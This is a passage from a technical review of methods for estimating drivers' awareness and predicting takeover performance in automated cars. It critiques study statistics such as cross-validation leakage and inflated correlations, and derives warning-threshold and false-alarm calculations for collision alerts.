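r² ≈ 1 − (error / standard deviation of the actual scores)²

The paper's figures for linear regression and for a random forest, which averages many trees, both imply a standard deviation of about 0.135. The last column of the table uses that value to calculate the correlation expected from each error.

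| Method | Software | Error | Reported correlation | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Matlab | 0.126 | 0.361 | 0.36 |
| Random forest | Matlab | 0.123 | 0.412 | 0.41 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | Python | 0.127 | 0.691 | 0.34 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees, the chosen method) | Python | 0.121 | 0.719 | 0.44 |

XGBoost made larger errors than linear regression, yet its reported correlation is nearly twice as high. Both unexpectedly high correlations come from methods that Zhou and colleagues ran in Python. Such correlations could occur with these errors if the predictions were spread much too narrowly or much too widely, but training that minimises the error should prevent this. The reported correlations are probably not comparable across methods, and about 0.44 is more believable for the chosen method. At that correlation, the eye measures would account for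 about a fifth of the variation in awareness. Predicting the average score for everyone would produce an error of about 0.135, so using the eye measures reduces the error by about a tenth.

Even this result may overstate how well the system would work for a new driver. Zhou and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the examples into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. They do not mention keeping each viewer's examples in the same part. If they divided the examples at random, the training data would contain about 30 of the 33 clips for every viewer in the test. Average pupil width was the second most influential eye measure, although it had no clear relationship with awareness. Pupil width differs from person to person, so the trees could have used it to identify viewers and base predictions on their usual performance.

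### Adding heart rate, skin response and age

Avetisyan and colleagues moved from video clips to a desktop driving simulator, where people played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove. The team recorded eye movements, heart rate and the skin's electrical response to arousal. Every 30 seconds, drivers rated their own awareness from 0 to 3 on a phone. Usable data from 44 of the 67 participants gave 1,634 examples. Boosted trees using the best 12 measures had a typical error of 0.89 on the four-point scale and a reported correlation of 0.78.

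This correlation is also doubtful. By the same formula as before, it is consistent with this error only if the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. The largest possible standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 3 is 1.5, which would require half the ratings to be 0 and the other half 3.

Age was the most influential measure, followed by how much the driver knew about automated cars. Neither changes during a drive, so neither can help detect whether a driver has become more aware since the takeover request. They can help predict how a particular person uses the rating scale. Each driver contributed about 37 examples on average, and neither Avetisyan and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues describe splitting the data so that no driver appeared in both the training and test sets.

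Oddly, more fixations on the game raised the estimate of awareness, and more fixations on the road ahead lowered it. Yet when the automation made mistakes in the same experiment, drivers looked at the road more, looked at the game less and rated their awareness higher. The trees may have picked up differences between people. For example, a confident driver might play a lot and give herself high ratings. The use of self-ratings makes this explanation more likely because they cannot reveal what a driver missed. Avetisyan and colleagues acknowledge that a single self-rating may not capture awareness fully and recommend objective tests.

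The 21 original measures cover the driver's body, background and gaze, but none describes the traffic, despite the name "context-aware". An estimator of this kind could give the same score to a driver who has seen the van and to one who has not.

### A judgement for each road user

An estimator has to consider each object separately to identify what a driver has missed. *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (Zhu, Misu and colleagues, 2021) took this approach at the Honda Research Institute, with data from 44 people who used a steering wheel and pedals to follow along with a projected driving video. The video stopped at eight road junctions for SAGAT questions about where the vehicles or pedestrians had been. The questions covered 28 target objects in total and produced 1,232 answers.

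For each object, Zhu and colleagues calculated several groups of measures from the ten seconds before the pause:

- **Gaze distance:** how far the driver's gaze was from the object at the pause, at its closest and on average.
- **Central and peripheral vision:** how long the object spent within 2.5, 4.1, 9.1 and 15 degrees of the gaze point, how close it was to that point on average, and how long ago it was last within each range.
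- **Position in the scene:** the object's size, its distance from the point where the road disappears, how long it was visible and how many other objects there were.
- **Object properties:** whether it was a vehicle or a pedestrian, how fast it moved, how much it stood out, what its traffic light showed and whether its path crossed the car's.
- **Memory:** whether the object was likely to be among the few that a person can hold in mind.

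The memory measure needed two stages. A first classifier estimated how likely the driver was to be aware of each object and ranked the objects accordingly. Zhu and colleagues then turned each rank R into a memory score:

M = tanh(R − N)

Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so objects ranked well inside the top N score close to −1 and those well outside it score close to 1. A second classifier used this score to lower the awareness estimate for objects that probably did not fit in memory. The best results came with N = 7, which matches the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind.

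| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answer "not aware" | 55.8% |
| Treat an object as noticed after a 120-millisecond look | 54.9% |
| Trained detector of fixations | 64.4% |
| Gaze distance and position | 62.0% |
| Gaze distance, position and vision | 62.3% |
| Gaze distance, position and object properties | 69.9% |
| Gaze distance, position, object properties and vision | 71.5% |
| All of these and memory | 72.4% |

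The simple looking rule did slightly worse than always answering "not aware", but gaze is still informative. When Zhu and colleagues varied how close the gaze had to be to an object, the rule ranked a noticed object above an unnoticed one about 71% of the time. A single fixed threshold discards much of that information.

The properties of the objects added the most, 7.9 percentage points. They don't measure where the driver looked, but they help because some things, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, are easier for almost anyone to notice. An estimator that relies on them partly predicts what a typical driver would notice, so it may fail with the unusual driver who overlooks something obvious. The vision measures added only 0.3 points without the object properties and 1.6 with them. Memory added 0.9 points, or about 11 of the 1,232 answers, while a broader measure of how well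 the method ranked the objects fell slightly.

Zhu and colleagues tested each version on a junction that was absent from its training data. This is a fair test of new scenes but not of new drivers, because the same 44 drivers appear in both the training and test data. They justify this with earlier evidence that awareness depends much more on the object than on the driver. The 1,232 answers cover only 28 objects, a small sample for learning what makes an object noticeable.

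A car would have trouble calculating some of these measures, because annotators outlined every object by hand and judged how much each one stood out. They also marked whether an object had crossed from one answer area to another in the last second before the pause, because a driver who had noticed the object might then choose the wrong area. That measure helps predict mistakes in the test, which are not the same as gaps in awareness.

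### Labels from the push of a button

In *Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, Biswas, Gupta and colleagues (2024) recorded when drivers first noticed a road user, which SAGAT cannot show. They asked 20 people to drive in virtual reality and press a button on the steering wheel as soon as they noticed a new road user. The buttons on the left were for vehicles and those on the right for pedestrians and two-wheelers, with four directions on each side. Software matched each press to an object and counted the driver as aware of it from then on. The 80 drives produced more than 320 minutes of data with a label for every road user in view.

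The method depends on drivers pressing the right button promptly. If a driver sees a cyclist but is too busy braking to press, the cyclist will be recorded as missed. The task may also make people search for road users more thoroughly than they normally would. When two similar objects appeared in the same direction, human reviewers decided which one the driver had meant, partly by checking where she had looked. A few labels therefore depend on gaze, which the estimator also uses as its input.

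The estimator takes two images as input. One shows the outlines of all road users in front of the car. The other shows where the driver has looked in the past ten seconds, as dots that fade with age. Software leaves out saccades and shifts older dots to account for the car's movement, so that a dot on a parked van stays on the van as the car approaches.

An image-segmentation network then labels each pixel of the picture as aware, unaware or background. Each object gets the most common label among its pixels, ignoring background. Unnoticed objects tend to be far away and cover few pixels, so Biswas and colleagues gave pixels from those objects 20 times the weight in training. They also excluded objects that the driver had noticed more than ten seconds earlier, because the picture no longer contained the glance that explained her awareness.

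The network estimates awareness for a whole scene in 11 milliseconds, regardless of the number of road users. Biswas and colleagues compared it with simpler methods on drivers whose data was not used in training.

| Method | Accuracy | "Unaware" verdicts that were correct | Unnoticed objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "unaware" | 53.0% | 53% | 100% |
| Looked at it, so noticed it | 46.9% | 41% | 54% |
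| Measures based on Zhu and colleagues | 65.5% | 66% | 69% |
| Segmentation network | 72.3% | 73% | 77% |

As in Zhu and colleagues' study, treating every look as awareness did worse than ignoring the driver's eyes. The accuracy of 46.9% is hard to reconcile with the other two figures in that row, which would imply about 34% if 53% of the objects went unnoticed, but the conclusion holds with either figure. The network was right more often, but the driver had noticed more than a quarter of the road users it classed as unnoticed, so a car that warned her about all of them would often tell her something she already knew.

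The network's 72.3% and Zhu and colleagues' 72.4% aren't directly comparable because the studies used different scenes, drivers and definitions of awareness. On Biswas and colleagues' data, the network scored about seven points higher than Zhu and colleagues' method. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method because Biswas and colleagues had to rebuild it from its description, left out the memory measure and most of the object properties, and could train it on only about 15% of their training data. The network's result comes from 16 test drives, possibly by as few as four people.

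In further tests, accuracy fell to 64.8% with only five seconds of gaze history and was 69.3% with 20 seconds. Leaving the saccades in reduced accuracy to 66.7%. Drawing all the dots equally bright reduced it less, to 69.7%, so where the driver had looked mattered more than exactly when. Accuracy fell to 54.3% when the network received an ordinary camera picture instead of the outlines. The simulator supplied those outlines without errors, but a car on the road would have to detect the objects itself and would miss some.

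The network's input covers only the last ten seconds, so it cannot distinguish a driver who checked the van 12 seconds ago from one who never did. Takeovers add a further difficulty, because the people in this experiment were driving and watching the road throughout. When a driver looks up from her book, her recent gaze history contains almost nothing but the page. The network would probably classify her as unaware of everything, which may well be correct but does not help the car select what to show her first. Its predictions could become useful over the next few seconds as she looks around, but neither Biswas and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested drivers in that situation.

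### Letting other people judge

Gopinath and colleagues estimated awareness for every part of the road video, including things other than road users. Their network takes the video and the driver's gaze and produces a heat map of what the driver has attended to and probably still remembers. They trained it using the assumptions that awareness rises where the driver looks, fades with time and follows objects as they move, and that the total amount stays roughly constant because attention is limited.

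Twenty-three people watched driving video totaling 6.2 hours. Much of it was watched more than once, by the same person or by different people, which produced 24.5 hours of gaze recordings. Annotators then watched about 54,000 short sequences with the viewer's gaze marked on the video and rated, from 1 to 5, how aware they thought the viewer was of a randomly chosen spot. The viewers themselves did not report what they had noticed.

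The network's ratings were much closer to the annotators' than those of a simpler method that spread each gaze point over the area around it. With ratings from 0 to 1, the network's mean squared error was 0.138, against 0.425 for the simpler method. But the simpler method is a weak baseline, since rating every spot 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25.

The labels limit what this result can establish. An annotator who sees the gaze land on a motorcycle will usually conclude that the viewer noticed it, and the network is trained to match these labels. It can therefore reproduce a sensible observer's guess, but it has no examples from which to learn that a viewer looked straight at the motorcycle and failed to see it. Gopinath and colleagues describe the labels as imperfect and as a first step.

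### Vision-language models and the newest systems

Vision-language models could add knowledge about why an object matters. In *Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model*, Hamid, Akbar and colleagues (2025) trained one to describe changes in drivers' attention in words, because a heat map does not show which object the driver is monitoring or why. After training on just 80 expert-refined examples, the model produced descriptions closer to human-written ones than it had before. Such descriptions could help engineers review recordings from driver monitoring systems. They cover where attention went, but Hamid and colleagues did not test whether drivers had understood what they saw.

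*From Scene to Object* (2026) explains that precise locations are harder for these models because they reason mostly in text and struggle to turn that reasoning into an exact map of where a driver looks. The paper belongs to a line of research that uses the road scene to predict where drivers will look. Such predictions can help a car identify what deserves attention, but the car must still determine whether its own driver has attended to it.

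Newer systems have made progress with the first step, identifying the object the driver is looking at. Sharma and colleagues work with recordings from real driving, and the fast detector in Deng and colleagues' comparison can identify objects at the speed a car needs. These results measure whether software can tell what the driver is looking at, while the older figures of about 72% measure whether it can tell what the driver has noticed, so the newer results do not supersede the older ones. A system could identify every gaze target correctly and still score only 46.9% on Biswas and colleagues' test if it counted every look as awareness. Biswas and colleagues have published their data and code, so developers of newer systems can run that test.

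## Predicting how fast and how well a driver will take over

A car can predict whether the driver will respond to a takeover request, how long she will need and how well she will then drive, instead of estimating what she knows. At the roadworks, such a system might predict that a driver in her state, in this traffic, will need five seconds and will probably brake hard, but it would not detect that she has missed the van.

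Developers train these predictors on recorded takeovers. Software summarises the sensor data from a window of time before each takeover request and pairs the summary with what the driver then did. The model learns which patterns tend to come before slow or poor takeovers. On the road, it would have to run continuously because an unplanned request can come at any moment.

### What goes into a prediction

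The usual inputs describe the driver, her current task and the traffic. A camera can measure how much of the time she looks at the road, how often she glances up from her book and how wide her pupils are. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light.

Other sensors measure the body's response to effort and stress. Skin conductance rises when arousal makes a person sweat slightly, and software counts the peaks and measures their height. Heart measures include the average rate and its variability, meaning how unevenly the beats are spaced. A common measure of variability uses the N gaps between successive beats:

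RMSSD = √[ Σ (next gap − this gap)² / (N − 1) ]

If three successive gaps between heartbeats last 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds, the changes are 50 and −60 milliseconds, and RMSSD, the root mean square of those changes, is about 55 milliseconds. Stress and mental effort usually lower RMSSD. A smartwatch can record both heart rate and skin conductance, but the driver has to wear one.

Some predictors also use the driver's age, experience or answers to a questionnaire. The output may be a class, such as "fast" or "slow", or a number of seconds that the car can compare with the time budget.

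### The early predictors

Du, Tilbury and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, had 102 students do a memory task on a tablet in a simulator until the car asked them to take over, with a time budget of four or seven seconds. The eight events included roadworks, cyclists and missing lane markings. After each one, the drivers rated their own performance from 0 to 100, and the researchers split the ratings at the median into "good" and "bad". A random forest using 34 measures of gaze, heart and skin, plus traffic density and time budget, predicted the right label 70.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

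With a shorter window, the forest did better with its 13 most useful measures (67.4%) than with all 36 (64.9%). Five of the 13 came from heartbeats. None described the traffic or the time budget, which is odd because four seconds is plainly less comfortable than seven. Like the awareness estimators, the forest may have learned to recognise individuals, in this case by their pulse, and to predict their usual ratings. The researchers rescaled the body measures to reduce individual differences, but do not report doing the same for the ratings.

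Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2020), in *DeepTake*, reported much higher accuracy. They analysed 17 people aged 18 to 30, who each went through 45 events in a simple simulator with a single monitor. In 18 events the car correctly warned of a hazard, in 9 it failed to warn, and in 18 it gave a false alarm. A small neural network used the ten seconds before each event, including the driver's current task, her stress questionnaire and the car's speed and position. Separate versions made three predictions:

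| Prediction | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the driver takes over | Yes or no | 96% |
| Takeover time | Under 2.6 s, 2.6–6.1 s, over 6.1 s | 93% |
| Takeover quality | Car moves sideways by 3.5–7 m (high), 7–10 m (medium) or under 3.5 m (low) | 83% |

A sideways movement under 3.5 metres counted as low quality because the car had stayed in the lane with the obstacle. When the researchers split takeover time into five classes, accuracy fell to 77%.

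These figures need some caution. The paper's roughly two million observations are individual sensor readings from only 765 events. On the same data, the best of six other methods classified 73% of takeover times correctly, and the other five classified between 36% and 64% correctly. The network also received the distance to the hazard, which might have helped it separate real alarms from false ones. That would improve its predictions of whether people took over, even if it detected nothing about their state.

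*Measuring and Predicting Drivers' Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US-based AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, recorded 32 drivers who played Tetris until the automation reached its limit. A random forest again gave the best predictions. Its most important input was skin conductance, followed by heart rate.

The three teams chose different windows. Du and colleagues tried every length up to 40 seconds and got their best result at 36, though they considered 18 more practical. Pakdamanian and colleagues chose 10 seconds, and Han and colleagues found that predictions were best at 11. Ten seconds contain only about a dozen heartbeats, too few for a stable measure of heart rate variability, while a long window mixes the driver's present state with what she was doing half a minute ago. Choosing the window that scores best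 on the available data also somewhat inflates the reported accuracy.

### How much the body's signals add

A random forest can use heart rate without showing why it helps. *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, looks for the reason with a structural equation model, which fits several linked regressions at once so that a signal can relate to the takeover directly or through something in between, such as workload. In a simulator, 42 drivers each completed 21 takeovers, which combined three situations (a motorway exit, an accident and fog) with six spoken mental tasks or no task. The researchers averaged the drivers' signals over the two minutes before each takeover request.

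The signals related to takeover time and quality only indirectly, through workload and trust. Drivers with a higher workload took longer to take over. Drivers who trusted the automation more also took longer, but then drove more smoothly.

The strength of an indirect path is the product of its links. For eye activity and takeover time, there are two paths, one through workload and one through trust:

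(0.08 × 0.202) + (0.29 × 0.137) = 0.056

The units are standard deviations, so a driver whose eye activity is one standard deviation above average would take about one-eighteenth of a standard deviation longer to respond. The figures for heart and skin signals were smaller, at about 0.02. The model cannot establish cause, because the researchers chose the direction of its arrows in advance and drivers reported their trust and workload only after each takeover. It also misses one of the paper's six thresholds for acceptable fit.

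Skin conductance was the best input for Han and colleagues but matters little here, possibly because it identifies individual people. Wang and colleagues found that individual differences affected skin conductance more than anything else they measured.

Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, found that the hazard affected takeovers far more than the driver's mental task did. In their study, 38 drivers took over when a pedestrian walked into the road or when a crashed or stopped vehicle blocked a lane. Before the takeover request, the drivers were holding a conversation, doing a spoken memory task or doing nothing. Measured from their first steering or pedal input, drivers with no task took 15.1 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to deal with the vehicle. The conversation and the memory task changed the time for the pedestrian by less than half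 a second, which was not significant.

Heart-rate variability did not differ reliably between hazards or between tasks overall. Unexpectedly, drivers with no secondary task had more skin conductance responses before the pedestrian appeared than drivers doing the memory task, about five per event against about two. The drivers with no secondary task also rated the experience as more demanding. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching an automated car and waiting for something to go wrong is itself a strain. A predictor that treated high arousal as a sign of distraction would have wrongly classified these drivers as distracted.

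The study's design exaggerates the importance of context in some respects. The pedestrian always came before the crash, so drivers had more practice by the time they encountered the crash. Timing started at the driver's first input, so it excluded reaction time. Both tasks also left the driver's hands and eyes free, unlike reading a book, and the earlier comparison of experiments found that handheld devices delayed takeovers much more than hands-free tasks did. Still, a predictor without information about the hazard lacks an important input, and the car may not have that information before an unplanned request.

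### Predicting the number of seconds

A class such as "2.6 to 6.1 seconds" is too broad for setting a time budget, so Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the time itself in *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*. They used the same simulator experiment as the earlier comparison of awareness and spare capacity. Drivers in that experiment had to avoid two crashed cars on a motorway, at three traffic densities and three levels of memory task.

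The main input was how much spare capacity drivers felt they had. The researchers compared it with 13 driver characteristics, including age, mileage, attitude to risk and trust in the automation.

| Input | Average error | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 13 driver characteristics | 1.00 s | 1% |
| Perceived spare capacity | 0.94 s | 13% |
| Both | 0.94 s | 14% |

These gains are small. Based on the paper's figures, predicting the average time for everyone would give a root-mean-square error of about 1.31 seconds. The best model's error was 1.21 seconds, about 7% lower.

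The paper also reports a near-perfect correlation of −0.98 between spare capacity and takeover time, with this line:

average takeover time = 3.01 − 0.33 × spare capacity

The researchers grouped takeovers by capacity score and averaged the times in each group. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual takeovers, and a car has to predict those differences.

Even the 13% overstates how well capacity ratings could forecast a takeover, because drivers gave them afterward. One statement they rated was that they had "responded to the takeover request promptly", so the ratings partly measured the outcome they were used to predict. A car would have to estimate spare capacity beforehand. This may be feasible to some extent, since traffic density, the current task and the driver's characteristics together explained 39% of the variation in capacity, with traffic density the most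 important. But the researchers did not test whether capacity estimated this way could predict takeover time.

### Would it work for a new driver?

As with awareness estimators, the fairest test uses drivers who are absent from the training data. None of these studies clearly reports one.

| Study | Drivers | Takeovers | Tested on unseen drivers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 102 | 684 | Not stated |
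| Pakdamanian and colleagues | 17 | 765 events | Unclear |
| Han and colleagues | 32 | Not given in the summary | Not stated in the summary |
| Wang and colleagues | 42 | 812 | No, the model only explains associations |
| Liang and colleagues | 57 | 479 | No, takeovers split at random |
| Azimi and colleagues | 38 | Up to 228 | No predictive model |

Pakdamanian and colleagues say they divided their data at random, which would put the same people in both the training and test sets, but elsewhere they say they kept each person's data in one group. With only 17 people, these two methods could give very different results.

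Han and colleagues suggest personalised models, which learn from one driver over time and would use individual differences to improve their predictions. These models need examples of that driver taking over. A simulator can produce 45 takeover events in an hour, but a driver on a motorway may go for weeks without an unplanned takeover request. The model would therefore have the least data on a driver when she is new to the car.

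### How a good average can hide the dangerous error

Accuracy gives equal weight to a predictor's two kinds of error. If the predictor classifies a ready driver as unready, the car may warn her needlessly or slow down too soon. If it classifies an unready driver as ready, the car may hand control to someone who cannot use it.

Suppose drivers are unready in 50 out of 1,000 takeovers. A predictor that always outputs "ready" is 95% accurate but misses all 50. A second predictor detects 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 ready drivers. It is much safer, even though it is only 89.5% accurate. Developers should therefore report what share of unready drivers the system detects and how many false alarms it raises.

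The labels can also hide which takeovers were dangerous. Du and colleagues split their ratings at the median, so about half the takeovers would have counted as bad even if all of them had been safe. A model trained on those labels learns to separate the worse half from the better half, and its training gives no extra weight to the rare takeover that ends in a crash.

Researchers may also discard failed takeovers before training. Liang and colleagues removed 16 takeovers in which drivers took control too early or forgot to press the button that activated the manual controls. Azimi and colleagues excluded trials in which they could identify no steering or pedal input. Excluding these cases makes sense when measuring takeover time, but a driver who forgets the button on a real motorway has failed to take over, and a predictor trained on the cleaned data has had no examples of that failure to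 learn from.

Predictions in seconds have the same weakness. With a typical error of 1.2 seconds and errors that follow a bell curve, about one takeover in 40 would come at least 2.4 seconds later than predicted. At 100 km/h, the car covers 67 metres in those 2.4 seconds. Real takeover times include more very slow responses than a bell curve would give, so the true risk is probably higher. It would be safer to predict the time within which 99 out of 100 drivers in the same state would respond, but estimating that takes far more data than a few hundred takeovers.

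### Predicting the outcome or estimating awareness

The strongest argument for predicting takeover outcomes is that a car can measure them. It can record when the driver steered, how hard she braked and how close she came to another vehicle, without anyone interrupting her to ask what she had noticed. A manufacturer could collect these records from thousands of cars. Outcomes also reflect everything that affects the driver's readiness, including things an awareness estimate would leave out, such as a laptop in front of the steering wheel.

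Observed outcomes are still imperfect labels, because a lucky merge counts as a success. They are also specific to one system design, since takeover times depend on the time budget. Once a car acts on its predictions, it also changes the outcomes. If it slows down because it expects a poor takeover and the takeover then goes well, the prediction will look like a false alarm.

In the earlier comparison of awareness and spare capacity, Liang and colleagues found that adding spare capacity to the driver's characteristics as a predictor reduced the prediction error for hardest braking by 13%, for strongest acceleration by 14% and for sharpest steering by 10%. Awareness did not significantly improve any of these predictions. Neither measure helped predict the minimum time to collision, the quality measure closest to an actual crash.

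This is evidence against using a general awareness score to predict how smoothly someone will drive. It is weaker evidence against awareness itself as a predictor, because the researchers did not test whether a driver had noticed a particular car. The comparison was also not a true forecast, since the inputs for spare capacity included how soon the driver first checked a side mirror, which might happen only after the takeover request.

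The choice also depends on how the car will use the result. If the car only has to decide whether to ask earlier or slow down, a prediction that the driver will take five seconds and brake hard may be enough, and knowing whether she has noticed the van adds little. If the car is going to direct her attention, the prediction is no use by itself, because a driver who has missed the van and one who is still holding her book may both be slow but need different help. A car could combine the two by including estimates of what the driver has noticed in the inputs to the takeover prediction. None of these studies tested that combination with a separate estimate for each road user.

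## Deciding when to warn the driver

The driver at the roadworks has looked up from her book, and the car estimates a 30% chance that she has not noticed the van in the next lane. If the car gives no warning and she has missed the van, she may pull out in front of it. If it warns her about a van she has already seen, it distracts her at a busy moment and gives her a reason to ignore the next warning. The car needs a rule for deciding whether to warn her, based on the estimated chance that she has missed the van and how much harm each error could do.

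### The warning threshold

Let p be the probability that the driver is unaware of a hazard. B is the benefit of warning an unaware driver, and C is the cost of warning one who is already aware, in the same units. A warning gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth:

pB − (1 − p)C

The car should warn when this is more than zero. Rearranging pB > (1 − p)C gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore:

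warn if p > C / (B + C)

If B and C are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the car should warn only if the driver is more likely than not to be unaware. If B is nine times C, the threshold is 0.1, and the car should warn even if she probably knows about the hazard. A 30% chance that she has missed the van justifies a warning if B is more than about 2.3 times C.

The rule works only if the estimates match real frequencies. When an estimator puts the probability that a driver is unaware at 0.3, the driver should be unaware in about 30% of those cases. Biswas and colleagues trained a network to classify road users as noticed or unnoticed. Its raw output probably overstates unawareness, because pixels from unnoticed road users had 20 times the weight in training. Developers can correct such a bias by comparing the output with measured awareness in drivers who were not in the training data.

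### How urgency and time change the threshold

B depends on how bad a collision would be and how much a warning reduces the risk of one:

B = H × (u − w)

H is the harm of a collision, and C is the harm of a false alarm. For an unaware driver, u is the chance of a collision without a warning, and w is the chance with one. Suppose a collision is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, so H = 1,000 and C = 1. The risks in this table are illustrative, not measured.

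| Time left | Risk without a warning (u) | Risk with a warning (w) | Benefit (B) | Warn if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.5% | 0.2% | 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 s | 3.0% | 0.6% | 24 | 0.04 |
| 3 s | 6.0% | 3.0% | 30 | 0.03 |
| 1 s | 9.5% | 9.3% | 2 | 0.33 |

A warning adds little with ten seconds left to respond, because the driver will probably check her mirror without help, and with one second left she has no time to use it. A warning helps most between those times, so the car should warn her then even if there is only slight reason to suspect she is unaware. Predicting her response time helps identify that period. If she is still holding her book and will need five seconds to respond, a warning with three seconds left comes too late, and the most useful time to warn her is earlier.

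The rule compares warning now with never warning, but a car with ten seconds left can also wait a second to detect whether the driver checks her mirror. If she does, the car avoids a false alarm. Waiting makes less sense with three seconds left, when each second of delay makes the warning much less useful.

### Why a fairly accurate estimator can raise many false alarms

An estimator's results also depend on how often drivers are unaware. In Biswas and colleagues' test, drivers were unaware of 53% of the road users. The network identified 77% of these, and 73% of its "unaware" predictions were correct.

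Out of every 1,000 road users in that test, drivers would miss 530, and the network would correctly flag 408 of those. If those 408 are 73% of its "unaware" predictions, it makes 559 such predictions, of which 151 are wrong. Drivers would have noticed the other 470 road users, so the network would wrongly flag 151 of them, or about 32%.

An attentive driver misses far fewer than half of the road users around her. If she misses 50 out of 1,000 (5%), the network detects about 38 of those 50, but it also flags 32% of the 950 she noticed, which produces about 305 false alarms.

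| Share of road users unnoticed | Useful warnings per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Misses per 1,000 | Warnings that are useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (attentive driver) | 38 | 305 | 12 | 11% |
| 53% (the test) | 408 | 151 | 122 | 73% |
| 90% (driver who has just looked up) | 693 | 32 | 207 | 96% |

These figures assume that the network finds 77% of unnoticed road users and wrongly flags 32% of noticed ones in every situation. Those rates may not hold, because the few road users an attentive driver misses may be harder for the network to identify, and a driver who has just put down a book has a very different gaze history from the drivers in the test.

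The table also gives the probabilities for the warning rule. For the attentive driver, p is only 0.11 after an "unaware" prediction, so a warning is worthwhile only if B is more than about 8 times C. After an "aware" prediction, p is still nearly 0.02, so a warning is worthwhile if B is more than about 56 times C. The network's prediction therefore affects the decision only when B is between 8 and 56 times C. For smaller risks the car should not warn the driver, and for greater ones it should warn regardless of the prediction.

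A stricter estimator would help an attentive driver. Biswas and colleagues also tested a version whose training data included road users that the driver had noticed more than ten seconds earlier. It found only 58% of the unnoticed road users, but 80% of its "unaware" predictions were correct. If 5% of 1,000 road users went unnoticed, it would give about 29 useful warnings and 155 false ones, which is 9 or 10 fewer useful warnings and about 150 fewer false ones than the other version. That makes it the better choice unless giving one more useful warning matters more than avoiding about 16 false alarms.

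Another remedy is to consider only road users that pose a danger. Suppose one in twenty could get in the car's way, and the driver misses 5% of these too. For every 1,000 road users, the car would then give about 2 useful warnings and 15 false ones. The proportion of useful warnings would still be 11%, but every warning would concern a dangerous road user, so B would be much larger and a p of 0.11 might be well above the threshold. The proportion would fall to about 5% if drivers missed only 2% of dangerous road users. That lower rate is plausible, since people in Gugerty's experiments remembered the most hazardous cars best in heavy traffic.

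Zhu and colleagues propose a similar combination, in which one system estimates what the driver has noticed and another estimates which objects are important. They leave the question of when to warn the driver for later research.

When a driver has just looked up from a book, the network would flag nearly three-quarters of the road users around her, but she can take in only a few warnings within a seven-second time budget. The system therefore has to choose which warnings to show her mainly by estimated danger.

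### What false alarms cost

A warning can be a false alarm even when the system has correctly identified a threat. The chapter *Adapting Collision Warnings to Estimates of Driver Distraction* points out that an attentive driver may regard an alert about a slowing car ahead as a nuisance.

Such alerts are common with forward collision warning, which alerts the driver when her car is getting too close to the vehicle ahead. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (Biswas, Gideon and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of real driving in which observers rated 92% of these warnings (1,873 of 2,033) as a nuisance or as cases where a crash was unlikely. The warnings went to 37 people who each drove a car for four weeks. Together they drove for more than 2,200 hours and received almost one warning an hour.

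People who receive many needless alerts may start to ignore them or switch them off, an effect known as alert fatigue. Both of Biswas's teams give this as a reason to model driver awareness, but the study they cite is about alerts in a computer system for clinicians. That study makes alert fatigue plausible in drivers but doesn't measure how large the effect is for them.

Alert fatigue raises C, because each false alarm weakens later warnings. It also reduces the expected benefit of a warning from B to rB, where r is the fraction of warnings the driver responds to, because a driver who ignores a warning gets no benefit from it. The threshold becomes C / (rB + C). If B is nine times C, the threshold is 0.10 for a driver who always responds and 0.18 for one who responds half the time. A car that has given too many false alarms should therefore be more selective about when it warns.

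The drawbacks of a warning also differ between drivers. In *The PRORETA 4 City Assistant System*, Schwehr, Luthardt and colleagues describe a test car that advises drivers when to turn left across oncoming traffic. They argue that a sporty driver would find cautious advice patronising, while a cautious driver would find bolder advice dangerous. Their system therefore adapts its advice to the driver's current style as well as to where she is looking.

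### Collision warnings that take account of attention

A conventional forward collision warning calculates how much distance the driver needs to stop safely if the car ahead brakes hard:

D = v × t + v² / 2a − v₁² / 2a₁

Here v and a are the speed and maximum deceleration of the driver's own car, v₁ and a₁ are those of the car ahead, and t is the driver's reaction time. The car warns when the gap is shorter than D. (The formula as printed in the paper by Biswas, Gideon and colleagues squares the decelerations instead of the speeds, which would not give a distance.)

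Biswas, Gideon and colleagues added a term for what the driver believes. They assumed that a driver who looks away imagines the car ahead continuing at the speed she last saw. If that imagined speed is v̂₁, the warning distance grows by:

1.8 × (v̂₁ − v₁)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the driver looks down, and the car ahead then slows to 25 m/s. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s² for both cars, the conventional warning distance is 68 metres. The driver's mistaken belief that the car ahead is still travelling at 30 m/s adds another 9 metres, which is how much the gap shrinks in 1.8 seconds at a speed difference of 5 m/s. If the car ahead speeds up while she is looking away, the term is negative and the warning comes later.

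This design uses more information than AttenD, an earlier method that tracks only where the driver looks. AttenD gives the driver a two-second attention buffer, which drains while she looks away from the parts of the scene relevant to driving and refills when she looks back. It warns her when the buffer is empty. It treats a glance at the radio the same way whether the road ahead is clear or the next car is braking.

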